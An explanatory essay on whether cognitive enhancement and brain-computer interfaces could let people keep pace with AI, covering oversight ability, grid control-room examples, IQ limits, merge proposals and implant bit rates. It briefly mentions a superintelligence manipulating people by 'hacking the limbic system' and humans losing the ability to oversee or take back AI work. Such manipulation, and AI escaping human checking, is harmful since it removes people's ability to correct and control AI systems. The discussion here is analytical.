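# Human cognitive enhancement as a way to keep pace with advanced AI

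## What would keeping pace with AI require?

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental ability above what it would otherwise be. Schooling and coffee count, as would a drug that expanded working memory, a brain implant, or a change to an embryo's genes. Some technologists and philosophers see enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with advanced artificial intelligence that would otherwise surpass them.

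The idea responds to a worry about delegating work or decisions to AI systems. Early on, delegation is easy to undo because the people who used to do the work are still around and can tell when the software does it badly. But if the software keeps improving for ten years, those people could retire without anyone being trained to replace them, and the work could change into forms that no person ever did by hand. The organisation may still have the legal right to take the work back, but nobody on its staff would be able to do it or tell whether the AI was doing it well.

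Returning delegated work or decisions to people takes both permission and ability. Lawmakers have mostly written about permission. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026, the human overseers of a high-risk AI system must be in a position to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button. Someone still has to do the work after the system stops, which Article 14 does not address. Enhancement is one proposal for giving people the ability to do that work. Alternatives include slowing AI down.

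### Changing the person and equipping the person

In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) define cognitive enhancement broadly, as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" through better internal or external information processing. By that definition a notebook is an enhancement, and they count the World Wide Web among the most powerful yet developed. They use a broad definition partly to stop policymakers from fixating on biology. But it obscures the difference between internal and external enhancement, which matters for the question of keeping pace with AI.

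Drugs, gene edits and implants that alter memory or attention change the person, whereas a search engine is a tool the person uses. Some implants are also tools. Electrodes that let a paralysed patient move a cursor do the same job as a mouse, even though they are inside the head. A better test than location is to switch off the external machinery and see what the person can still do, though this test is rough because drugs wear off too.

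In 2009, Bostrom and Roache put the typical gain from biomedical methods at 10–20% on some laboratory task. They doubted how much of it would carry over to real work, but they expected such gains to be broad, since a drug that helps working memory should help with everything that relies on working memory. Mnemonic techniques can improve performance by 1,000% or more, but on little besides memorising lists. Bostrom and Roache thought external tools also produced large gains in narrow abilities. That is no longer true of all tools, because an assistant that runs on a large language model can help with a wide range of tasks.

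AI assistance is an awkward remedy for dependence on AI. An engineer who uses a second AI system to check the first one's plan now has to trust the second. That may well be an improvement if the two systems fail in different ways, but an engineer who needs AI to do the job still can't do it when the AI is down.

### Parity, checking and fallback in a control room

"Keeping pace" can mean at least three things: matching AI's performance (parity), judging its work reliably (checking), or doing essential tasks without it (fallback). The example of a power grid shows how much these differ.

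Engineers who run a high-voltage grid spend much of their effort on congestion, which occurs when more power flows down a line than it can safely carry. Congestion can cascade into a blackout if left alone. One cheap remedy is to reroute power by changing the grid's topology, meaning which lines connect to which busbar (the metal bar where circuits meet inside a substation). TenneT, a Dutch and German grid operator, has a tool for this called GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision aid in a high-voltage grid control room. The tool presents evidence for and against a range of options, and the control-room staff choose among them. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that results from the tool show that even simple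 switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10–20%.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* points out that such tools still only assist. Suppose a successor always finds better reconfigurations than the whole team of engineers can.

To match the AI, a team of grid operators would have to find equally good grid configurations equally fast. A substation with ten circuits and two busbars has 2¹⁰ ways of assigning circuits to bars, or 512 if you ignore which bar is which. Three such substations together have 512³, about 134 million. Engineering rules forbid many of these, and operators can rule out many more from experience, but they still have a very large number to search. The demonstration assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) produced its recommendations in less than a second. Speed isn't always decisive here, since operators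 anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance, but even a team with an hour to spare still has to find a good configuration.

Checking a solution takes less skill than finding one, at least in grid operation. Finding a good layout means searching through millions, but an engineer can test a proposed one with a single load-flow calculation, which works out from the physics how much power each line would carry and doesn't depend on the AI. She still needs knowledge to recognize when the software has used a bad wind forecast or left out the crew repairing a line that afternoon. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list four kinds of knowledge that operators must keep up: of the grid and how to control it, of what the AI can and cannot do, of their own strengths and weaknesses, and of how one colleague's decisions affect another's. Article 14 adds awareness of automation bias, the habit of accepting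 a machine's output because it is usually right. A checker can be good at all this and still be much worse than the software at finding solutions. Many other kinds of work have no equivalent of the load-flow calculation, and checking them may be close to redoing the work.

Fallback, in which people take over when automation fails, is a separate need with a real example. On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack took down three Ukrainian regional electricity distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other. It cut off approximately 225,000 people, according to ASIS International (2017), an association of security professionals. The attackers also wrecked some of the digital controls that operators needed for a remote restart. E&E News reports that crews still restored power within six hours because the substations had Soviet-era manual controls. They drove out to the substations and found the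 tripped breakers. The companies then kept running in a constrained mode. The lost automation was ordinary control software, not AI, so the case is an analogy, but it shows what fallback involves. *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, a later Congressional Research Service report, notes that some observers credit Ukraine's resilience to cyberattacks partly to operators' skill with manual overrides when they could not fully see the state of their control systems.

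All of this depended on manual switches and enough people who knew where they were, rather than on unusual intelligence. A drug that made every controller smarter would not have provided any more trucks to send out. E&E News reported that, after the attack, three American grid-security specialists were arguing for more people and more non-programmable backup controls on the most vital parts of the US grid. Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, said the industry could be run manually: "We used to do it." Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, was more guarded, since manual control is easier with staff in one small region than with a grid spread across several states.

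A person can doubt that enhancement would let humans match advanced AI and still support it. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, answers "No" and compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built in 1908 to race the Model T. The page still favours augmenting people, on the grounds that smarter humans might find a way out of the danger without matching a superintelligence.

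### What "smarter" runs together

In the control room, "smarter" can mean higher peak ability, so that someone solves a problem nobody on the team could solve before. It can also mean greater speed, more stamina, quicker learning, or more people able to do the work. A stimulant that keeps a controller alert at four in the morning improves her stamina but may not improve her understanding of power flow.

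Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* draws some of these distinctions for machines, separating speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates these with a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour, a team of Einsteins, and a mind that compares to others as Einstein does to someone with a severe intellectual disability.

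More hardware most directly increases the number of AI systems that can run. Anyone with a working system can add chips and run more copies, each starting with everything the original had learned, whereas a new grid engineer has to grow up and qualify. AI also has an advantage in stamina because software does not need sleep. People could take drugs to sleep less, but Bostrom and Roache point out that memory consolidates during sleep, so they may retain less of what they learn in the extra waking hours.

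Better hardware also increases speed, though the relationship is less simple. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, repeats his estimate that electronic components run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. These figures don't measure thinking speed, because an AI system may need a vast number of component steps for what a brain does in a few. Faster chips still speed up the whole system, but more chips help only with work that can be divided. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of ten people searching the internet for one fact, who find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

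People disagree about how far the number of researchers can make up for their quality. In the discussion under the same summary, one commenter claimed, based on his own unpublished counts, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so that adding scientists now accomplishes almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If the first account is right, a million copies of a competent AI researcher, or a million enhanced humans, would accomplish much less than one might expect.

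Peak ability is the hardest to raise, in machines or in people. More computing power can raise it in a machine, through longer training or longer work on each problem, but the gain depends on the method. In a person, the skull limits the amount of brain tissue, and evolution has already set how fast that tissue runs. One result is limited working memory. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists it among the well-known human handicaps relative to machines, along with slow reading, an inability to deliberate about two things at once, and rapid loss of unused skills. That last handicap concerns learning, and it matters when people are expected to take over from machines that fail. A controller who last switched a substation by hand nine years ago may not be a reliable backup.

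### IQ, and why an AI has no place on it

Most claims about how much a method could enhance people come in IQ points or standard deviations, so it helps to know what these are. To make an IQ test, psychologists give a set of problems to a large sample of people, rank the results, and fit the ranking to a bell curve with its average at 100. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread in a population, and on IQ tests one SD is 15 points:

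$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

where *z* is the number of SDs by which someone stands above or below the average. An IQ of 115 beats about 84% of people, and 130 beats about 98%. The score is a position in a queue. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 145 to 160 because the curve makes it so, and nobody has shown that the two contain the same amount of ability.

Measuring intelligence becomes a practical problem at the far end of the scale. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, sets the goal of creating many people 7 SDs above the mean. This is strong amplification, which means enhancement large enough to produce many people at or beyond the level of the best living thinkers. Weak amplification produces only small gains. On a bell curve, 6 SDs (IQ 190) is one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today.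 Seven SDs (IQ 205) is about one in a trillion, and a trillion is more than a hundred times the world's population. Nobody can calibrate a test on so few people, so "seven SDs" is an extrapolation. It shows how much enhancement someone is aiming for, but not much about what such a person could do.

Within the ordinary range, IQ is an informative measure. Bostrom and Roache call it an imperfect measure of people's general cognitive capacity, which they associate with better health, fewer accidents, lower mortality and more education. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is very imperfect but good enough as a proxy for people's problem-solving ability.

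Computer programs have long scored respectably on IQ tests. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015) describes an early program by Sanghi and Dowe that could handle only three types of nonverbal question, yet reached or slightly passed the human average of 100 on nine of twelve "IQ tests" from books and websites, though it cautions that the tests may not have been properly calibrated. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter explained in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that an IQ test assumes the taker can do more than answer IQ questions. That is obviously true of a human, or even an ape, but a computer may be built only to answer such questions and be nearly useless at anything else. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes the same point, saying that an IQ test measures how much human intelligence the taker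 has and assumes that the taker's intelligence is human.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the objection its exact form. They model the score on each test item as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where ξ is the underlying trait, λ shows how strongly the item reflects it, α is a baseline and ε is noise. Comparing two groups is legitimate only under measurement invariance: among test takers with the same ξ, the answers must follow the same distribution whichever group the taker belongs to. If learning that the taker is a machine changes what answers to expect, over and above its ability, the test isn't measuring the same thing in both. Their comparison is a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may well display a number. Their worked example concerns personality, where a language model that gives the same reply to every item can come out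 with a human-looking average, because half the items run in reverse. For intelligence tests they have shown less. Nobody, on their account, has earned the right to assume invariance, which is not the same as showing that it fails.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and doubt that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale. An overall score needs weights for every kind of task, and for each plausible set of weights, another that is about as plausible ranks the same systems differently. They use the term *strange intelligence* for a profile that is superhuman at some tasks and oddly incompetent at others. Even *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which adapts tests designed for humans to score AI systems across ten cognitive domains, reports a similar "jagged" profile for the models of its day.

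Software and engineers can still be compared on a particular task. We don't need a theory of general intelligence to check whether the software relieves the congestion with fewer interruptions than the engineers do. A 15-point IQ gain would move an average engineer past about a third of the human population, but someone would have to measure in the control room how much of the software's lead over her it would close.

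## Who says enhancement can keep people level with AI, and why?

People have proposed amplifying human intelligence for about as long as AI has been a field. In 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby ended his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* by arguing that it was possible. He reasoned that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right answer from many wrong ones. Since machines can select more powerfully than the people who design them, he argued, it should be possible to amplify intellectual power much as engines amplify muscle. His argument also covers a machine that does all the selecting by itself, which we would now call an AI.

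The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a closer partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). When he logged his own working hours, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by hunting for information or plotting graphs. He wanted a computer to take over that clerical work while a person set the goals and judged the results. He did not expect this arrangement to last, because he accepted that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little serious military thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

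Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, set out a broader programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person together with their language, tools, methods and training as one system, and looked for ways to improve any part of it. To show how much a tool shapes the work, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it. Engelbart worried that the world's problems were getting harder faster than people were getting better at solving them, and he wasn't trying to help people keep up with machines.

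Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. One route was AI, and another was to amplify humans, through biology or through computer interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhuman. Vinge thought amplification might well be easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in a human brain. But he didn't think it was clearly safer, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly and he suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

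### Musk on bandwidth

Elon Musk is probably the best-known person who now says enhancement can keep people level with AI. He founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both. He also founded xAI, which makes the AI system Grok.

Musk thinks the main problem is slow communication. In an August 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, in a day. His figure is roughly correct, although his reasoning is slightly off because a token usually carries several bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of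 information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter, so someone who speaks 15,000 words in a day puts out around 80,000 bits, or just under one per second.

Musk also said that an AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, so even a friendly one would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence. He compared this wait to "talking to a tree." He wants Neuralink to improve the "symbiosis" between humans and AI by giving people a faster connection, and he guessed that implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in about five years.

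Musk repeated the argument to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV on 23 September 2026, when he said he was optimistic about biological enhancement in the coming decade. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business news report, he said that human bandwidth peaks at about 100 bits per second and that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines. He also conceded that present devices are still very far from the rate he wants, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

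Musk says people can communicate at up to 100 bits per second but average less than one. If both figures are right, people leave over 99% of their existing capacity unused. They spend most of the day asleep, listening, or with nothing to say, and a faster connection wouldn't change that. The peak is the fairer figure for someone instructing an AI, but it is still ten billion times slower than a terabit per second. It's unclear how much even that person would gain from a faster link. Musk told Fridman that squeezing a thought into a few words may help people work out what matters in it, and that with a higher data rate they would probably become "far more verbose."

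He also has a theory of what humans would contribute. In the 2024 interview, he described the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and drives, as a "source of will." He said the cortex is much smarter but spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy. In his view, phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and AI might do the same in a benign future.

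I̶t is not obvious that the analogy carries over.

The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die together, so the cortex's survival depends on the limbic system in a way that an AI's would not. Musk has since undercut the theory himself by predicting that superintelligence "will hack your limbic system," as Shaikh reported in *Elon Musk Wants Neuralink to Tackle Neck and Back Pain*. If it can, the source of human will is no longer independent of the AI.

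### Altman and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that if two species both want to be the dominant one, they will fight over it. He therefore called a merge of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario," because everyone would then be on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a reference to the small program that starts up a computer and is then no longer needed.

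Altman used "merge" very loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot," which would not make anyone smarter. He thought the merge had already begun, citing as evidence that phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted he found the algorithms very hard to resist. These are odd examples to use in favour of merging, since in each one people are losing control to software.

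Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring us with them. Both sides have to join a shared team, and Altman gave humans a reason to want that but gave little reason why a far more capable AI would. Altman also presented the outcome as close to inevitable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) points out that such writing tends to treat the move beyond human limits as both a contest and a matter of fate. These two views are hard to reconcile, because people can lose a contest.

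Altman has continued the theme in softer terms. In a 2025 essay quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly." According to The Nation (2026), he posted on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them.

By then he had also co-founded Merge Labs to work on the merge. The company launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding, Observer reported. It aims to combine biological and artificial intelligence through high-bandwidth BCIs that anyone could use. Neuralink's surgeons open the skull so that a robot can sew threads into the brain, but Merge Labs hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue by connecting to neurons with molecules and sending information by ultrasound. The company says it is thinking "in decades rather than years," which is a problem for anyone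 counting on its products to keep people level with AI.

### Kurzweil and Buterin

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wants to enlarge the brain. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted that in the 2030s microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels. They would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which is heavily involved in language and planning, to simulated neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil reasons that the growth of the neocortex gave our ancestors abilities that other primates lack, until the skull limited further growth, and that the skull would not limit neurons in a data centre. R&D World reports that he expects humans and machines to merge by 2045, with intelligence expanding "a millionfold."

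Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned to the idea of merging humans with AI in November 2023 after finding fault with two other plans for superintelligence. One would put a single international body in charge of it. Buterin doubted that people would trust any such body, and noted that majorities in his informal Twitter polls preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any one group monopolise it. The other plan would have many competing AIs keep each other in check. He thought this was unstable because the strongest might pull ahead, and that even if it worked, humans could end up as pets.

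Buterin's middle path is to build AI as an extension of human thinking. It begins with ordinary software, such as image editors in which an artist and an AI revise a picture together. But he expected someone eventually to build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and he didn't believe that humans using tools with their hands could keep up with it. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain would follow, and perhaps uploading minds to computers. He argued that with human feedback at every step, people would have less reason to hand high-level planning over to the AI.

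A faster connection would not be enough to keep people level with AI. People take about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, and much longer to judge a plan, so a person giving feedback at every step would slow the system down however quickly the signals travelled. Buterin's plan therefore depends on its later stages, which would also speed up human thinking. He acknowledged that these stages get weird and that some are irreversible.

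In episode 222 of *The Jim Rutt Show*, Trent McConaghy argued for accelerating brain-computer interfaces as an answer to artificial superintelligence, which he had estimated was perhaps three to ten years away. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, argues that people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world.

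### The argument in four premises

These proposals differ a good deal, but most of them fit the same argument:

1. People fall behind AI mainly because they communicate too slowly or have too little raw mental ability.
2. Some technology can raise that rate or ability far enough to close the gap.
3. The technology will arrive before AI is out of reach.
4. The enhanced people, or the merged human-AI systems, will still be under human control.

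If all four hold, people can stay level with AI and remain in charge. Each claimant fills in the premises differently:

| Claimant | What people lack | Remedy | Timing | Why humans stay in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Communication speed | Brain implants | Perhaps a megabit per second by 2029 | Human drives supply the goals |
| Altman | A shared side with AI | Anything from electrodes to chatbots | Sooner than most people think | Everyone is on one team |
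| Merge Labs | Bandwidth | Molecules and ultrasound | Decades | Its stated aim includes human agency |
| Kurzweil | Neocortex | A link to simulated neurons | From the 2030s, with a merge by 2045 | The enlarged mind is still the person's |
| Buterin | Speed and involvement | BCIs, then biology and uploading | No date | Humans give feedback at every step |

Musk relies most heavily on the claim that communication is the bottleneck. Suppose the grid engineer from the control room had a perfect high-speed link to software that searches millions of network layouts. She could receive every layout the software considered, but she would still have to understand them. If what she lacks is ability, Musk's implant could work as designed and still not help her match the software. Kurzweil avoids this objection by proposing to add ability directly, but that requires far more ambitious technology.

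Every argument in the table except Altman's depends on the technology arriving in time. His depends on it less because he counts phones and chatbots as part of the merge, but that also makes it a weak answer to how people could match AI.

People who argue that enhancement can keep humans level with AI say least about control. Human control conflicts with their premise that technology can close the gap, because the more ability the machine part adds, the smaller the human share of the combined system. If Kurzweil is right about a millionfold expansion, the original brain would supply about a millionth of the total. He would answer that the person has grown, just as an adult is the same person as the child. He may be right, but counting the simulated neurons as part of the person does not settle who controls them, since they would run on hardware that somebody else owns and can update.

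### Smarter people without parity

A separate argument for enhancement, on the If Anyone Builds It website, doesn't require people to match AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind the site, want smarter people to work on the danger from AI, and Benson-Tilsen likewise wants more people who can solve hard problems.

Like the argument for keeping pace, this one calls for smarter humans because of AI, but their task would be to solve a research problem, such as how to make an AI reliably do what its builders intend. If the goal is to keep pace, an improvement that still leaves people far behind AI may be useless. But the research problem doesn't get harder just because AI systems get faster, so a modest improvement in the people working on it could help. This assumes they have time to finish, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to halt the development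 of superintelligence.

Licklider and Engelbart were closer to this second argument than to Musk's. They wanted people to solve problems they couldn't solve before, and neither measured success by whether a person could keep up with a computer.

### Commercial interests and medical uses

Some people who say that humans must merge with AI are selling both the AI and the means of merging. Musk has Grok and Neuralink, and investors valued Neuralink at $9 billion in 2025. Altman runs OpenAI and sits on the board of Merge Labs. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was joining the seed round and would collaborate on AI models for the research, and noted that Altman was a co-founder "in a personal capacity." OpenAI took the largest stake in that round, according to Gülen (2026) in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*.

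The two businesses support each other. More capable AI gives people more reason to buy an interface, and OpenAI expects interfaces to work better with AI that can interpret a user's intent from noisy signals. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported that entrepreneurs and investors expect people to be willing, and "perhaps compelled," to augment their brains to take advantage of advanced AI. Buterin worried about this in 2023, and wanted a security-focused open-source movement, rather than companies with proprietary products, to lead work on BCIs.

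None of this shows the argument is wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with forecasts from people who are raising money to make them come true. Some of the people making the argument seem to believe it. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment the children's intelligence.

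The medical case for BCIs is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on any of the four premises. In *The Merge*, Vance profiled Noland Arbaugh for LIFE magazine. Arbaugh is quadriplegic and used to operate a computer by tapping its screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, which lets him move a cursor by thinking about it, a large improvement on the stick. Vance describes this as having AI fused into his brain, which seems like an overstatement for a device that reads signals from his motor cortex.

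Neuralink has since connected its interface to Grok for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has left him unable to move or speak unaided. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) that he can silently say "Hey, Neuralink" and describe a task, and Grok takes over the computer and does it. This could give him back a good deal of independence. Delegating the work also gets around slow communication, since he needs to send only a short instruction, but it doesn't bring him any closer to matching an AI.

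Musk agrees that patients should come first. He told Fridman that because all surgery carries risk, it makes sense to start with the people who have the most to gain, though he hopes to let even them communicate faster than people normally can. He would consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of patients had used the implants for years with minimal risk. In January 2026, Observer reported that "a handful" of people had received one.

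## Would a brain-computer interface make people faster or smarter?

Implants have made some paralysed people much faster at using a computer. No implant has yet let anyone communicate faster than a healthy person can talk, and even a much faster link to a computer probably wouldn't improve anyone's thinking. A link dense enough to work as extra brain tissue might, but it would need far more connections than any implant has today.

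### From firing neurons to a cursor or a word

A neuron signals by producing a voltage spike that lasts about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect it. Neuralink's surgical robot places electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand and arm. In many paralysed people, this area still produces commands, but they no longer reach the muscles. The implant measures the activity on each electrode over a few hundredths of a second and sends the result to a computer by radio.

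A program called a decoder then turns the activity into movement. To calibrate it, the patient watches a target and tries to move a hand towards it while the software records which neurons fire. One neuron might fire 30 times a second when he tries to move right and 10 times a second when he tries to move left. No single neuron is reliable, so the decoder combines them all. A simple version is

$$v_t = a\,v_{t-1} + \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t}$$

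where *v* is the cursor's velocity, *r* is how far the firing rate on electrode *i* is above or below its usual level, and *w* is the direction and strength of the push that this electrode gives the cursor. The term with *a* carries over some of the previous velocity, so that the cursor glides instead of jittering. A second decoder looks for the activity that means "click." The patient sees where the cursor goes and corrects it. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French trade page that follows the company's announcements, participants stop thinking about their hand after a few minutes and simply send the cursor where they want it.

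Speech implants do much the same with the areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. The decoder estimates which phoneme (speech sound) the person is trying to make, and software assembles the phonemes into words. Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, received a Neuralink implant in January 2026. He calibrated it by speaking sentences aloud, then mouthing them, then imagining saying them without moving, according to Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026). Other implants decode typing. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a system in which each letter corresponds to one finger held up, down or curled, and a language model corrects the result. Some of the accuracy of these devices therefore comes from the patterns of English that the language model has learned.

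Writing signals into the brain is harder than reading them. Software can learn from examples what a pattern of brain activity means, even if no one understands why. To write, the device has to produce a pattern that the brain will treat as meaningful, but it can only use an electric current that makes a whole cluster of nearby neurons fire, whatever their separate jobs. This works best where the brain keeps an orderly map. Current in the touch area can produce a feeling in a particular finger, and *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which this feedback helped a person control a robotic arm.

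Restoring sight has been harder. The Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister wrote in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that after decades of work on retinal implants, every recipient was still legally blind. That assessment now looks too harsh. In trial results published in October 2025 for a newer implant called PRIMA, 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year had a clinically meaningful gain in visual acuity.

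Nobody has written a skill into a person's brain. Jiang gives the example of piano playing. A pattern copied from one pianist's cortex would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscle control and sense of touch, but the first pianist's brain had spent years adjusting to a different body. Stimulation might speed up practice, as some experimental memory prostheses try to speed up memorising, but the recipient would still have to practise.

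### What eight bits per second means

Researchers usually score cursor implants with a grid. In the version that *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* describes, one square turns green and the participant has ten seconds to select it. Selecting the wrong square counts as a failure. The standard formula for the bit rate is

$$B = \log_2(N-1)\times\frac{C-W}{T}$$

where *N* is the number of squares, *C* and *W* are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and *T* is the time in seconds. The logarithm counts how many yes-or-no questions it would take to pick out one square. The formula uses *N* − 1 because it sets one square aside as a delete key, and it subtracts wrong selections because a person typing would have to spend another selection deleting each one.

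Neuralink's version is a game called Webgrid, which anyone can play on the company's *Play Webgrid* page. Its grid has 35 rows and 35 columns, or 1,225 squares, so each net correct selection is worth log₂(1,224), or about 10.26 bits. Someone who makes 47 net correct selections in a minute averages 0.78 per second, or about 8 bits per second (0.78 × 10.26).

That's a large improvement on earlier devices. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, a 2017 paper from the BrainGate research consortium, reported average rates of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second for three participants. The two who had taken part in an earlier study had more than doubled their previous rates.

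But much of the score comes from the size of the grid. If the squares were keys and the same person typed 47 letters a minute, or about nine words, they would be communicating at 0.8 bits per second instead of 8, using Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. Keys can be much larger than Webgrid's squares, so the person would hit them faster. Still, a Webgrid score measures how quickly and precisely someone can point, and it isn't comparable with the information in speech or text.

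### How implants compare with typing and talking

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to Reuters. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) put the number at 26 in June, based on one post on X. No health regulator has approved the implant for general use.

According to Tesla Mag's summary of Neuralink's January report, able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants had reached that range, and one, Nick, had passed 10 in his first week. The best score at Neuralink, presumably by an employee with a mouse, is 17.1, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, in The News International, reported that the company claimed a new performance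 record for an implant on 1 October, but did not give the rate. So the best participants, who cannot move their hands, can now point about as well as an ordinary mouse user.

Implants are further behind at producing words. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that some Neuralink participants have typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, and that the company wants its speech trial to reach 140. According to *«Телепатия»* (2026), Neuralink announced on 28 October 2026 that one participant in that trial had reached 75 words per minute within his first week, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) points out that this result has no scientific or regulatory certification, whereas academic teams working on the same problem publish peer-reviewed papers.

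*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes a typing implant that let one of two participants produce 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares it with an earlier handwriting implant, at 18 words per minute, and a speech implant from Edward Chang's laboratory, at 78. The speech implant got about a quarter of the words wrong.

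The most convincing evidence comes from everyday use. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, received four electrode arrays in the speech area of his brain. Over more than 248 hours of conversation he averaged 32 words per minute with a system that was 97.5% accurate, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech*. By June 2026 he could talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

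The table converts all of these to bits per second, assuming five letters per word and one bit per letter, as Zheng and Meister do for typing. The conversion does not account for errors.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second of text |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant (Scientific American) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Typing implant (Scientific American) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Harrell's speech implant, in conversation (HotHardware) | 32 | 2.7 |
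| Neuralink, imagined finger movements (Tesla Mag) | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary typist | about 50 | 4.2 |
| Neuralink speech trial, one participant (*«Телепатия»*) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Speech implant from Chang's laboratory (Scientific American) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist (Zheng and Meister) | 120 | 10 |
| Narration at a comfortable pace (Zheng and Meister) | 160 | 13 |

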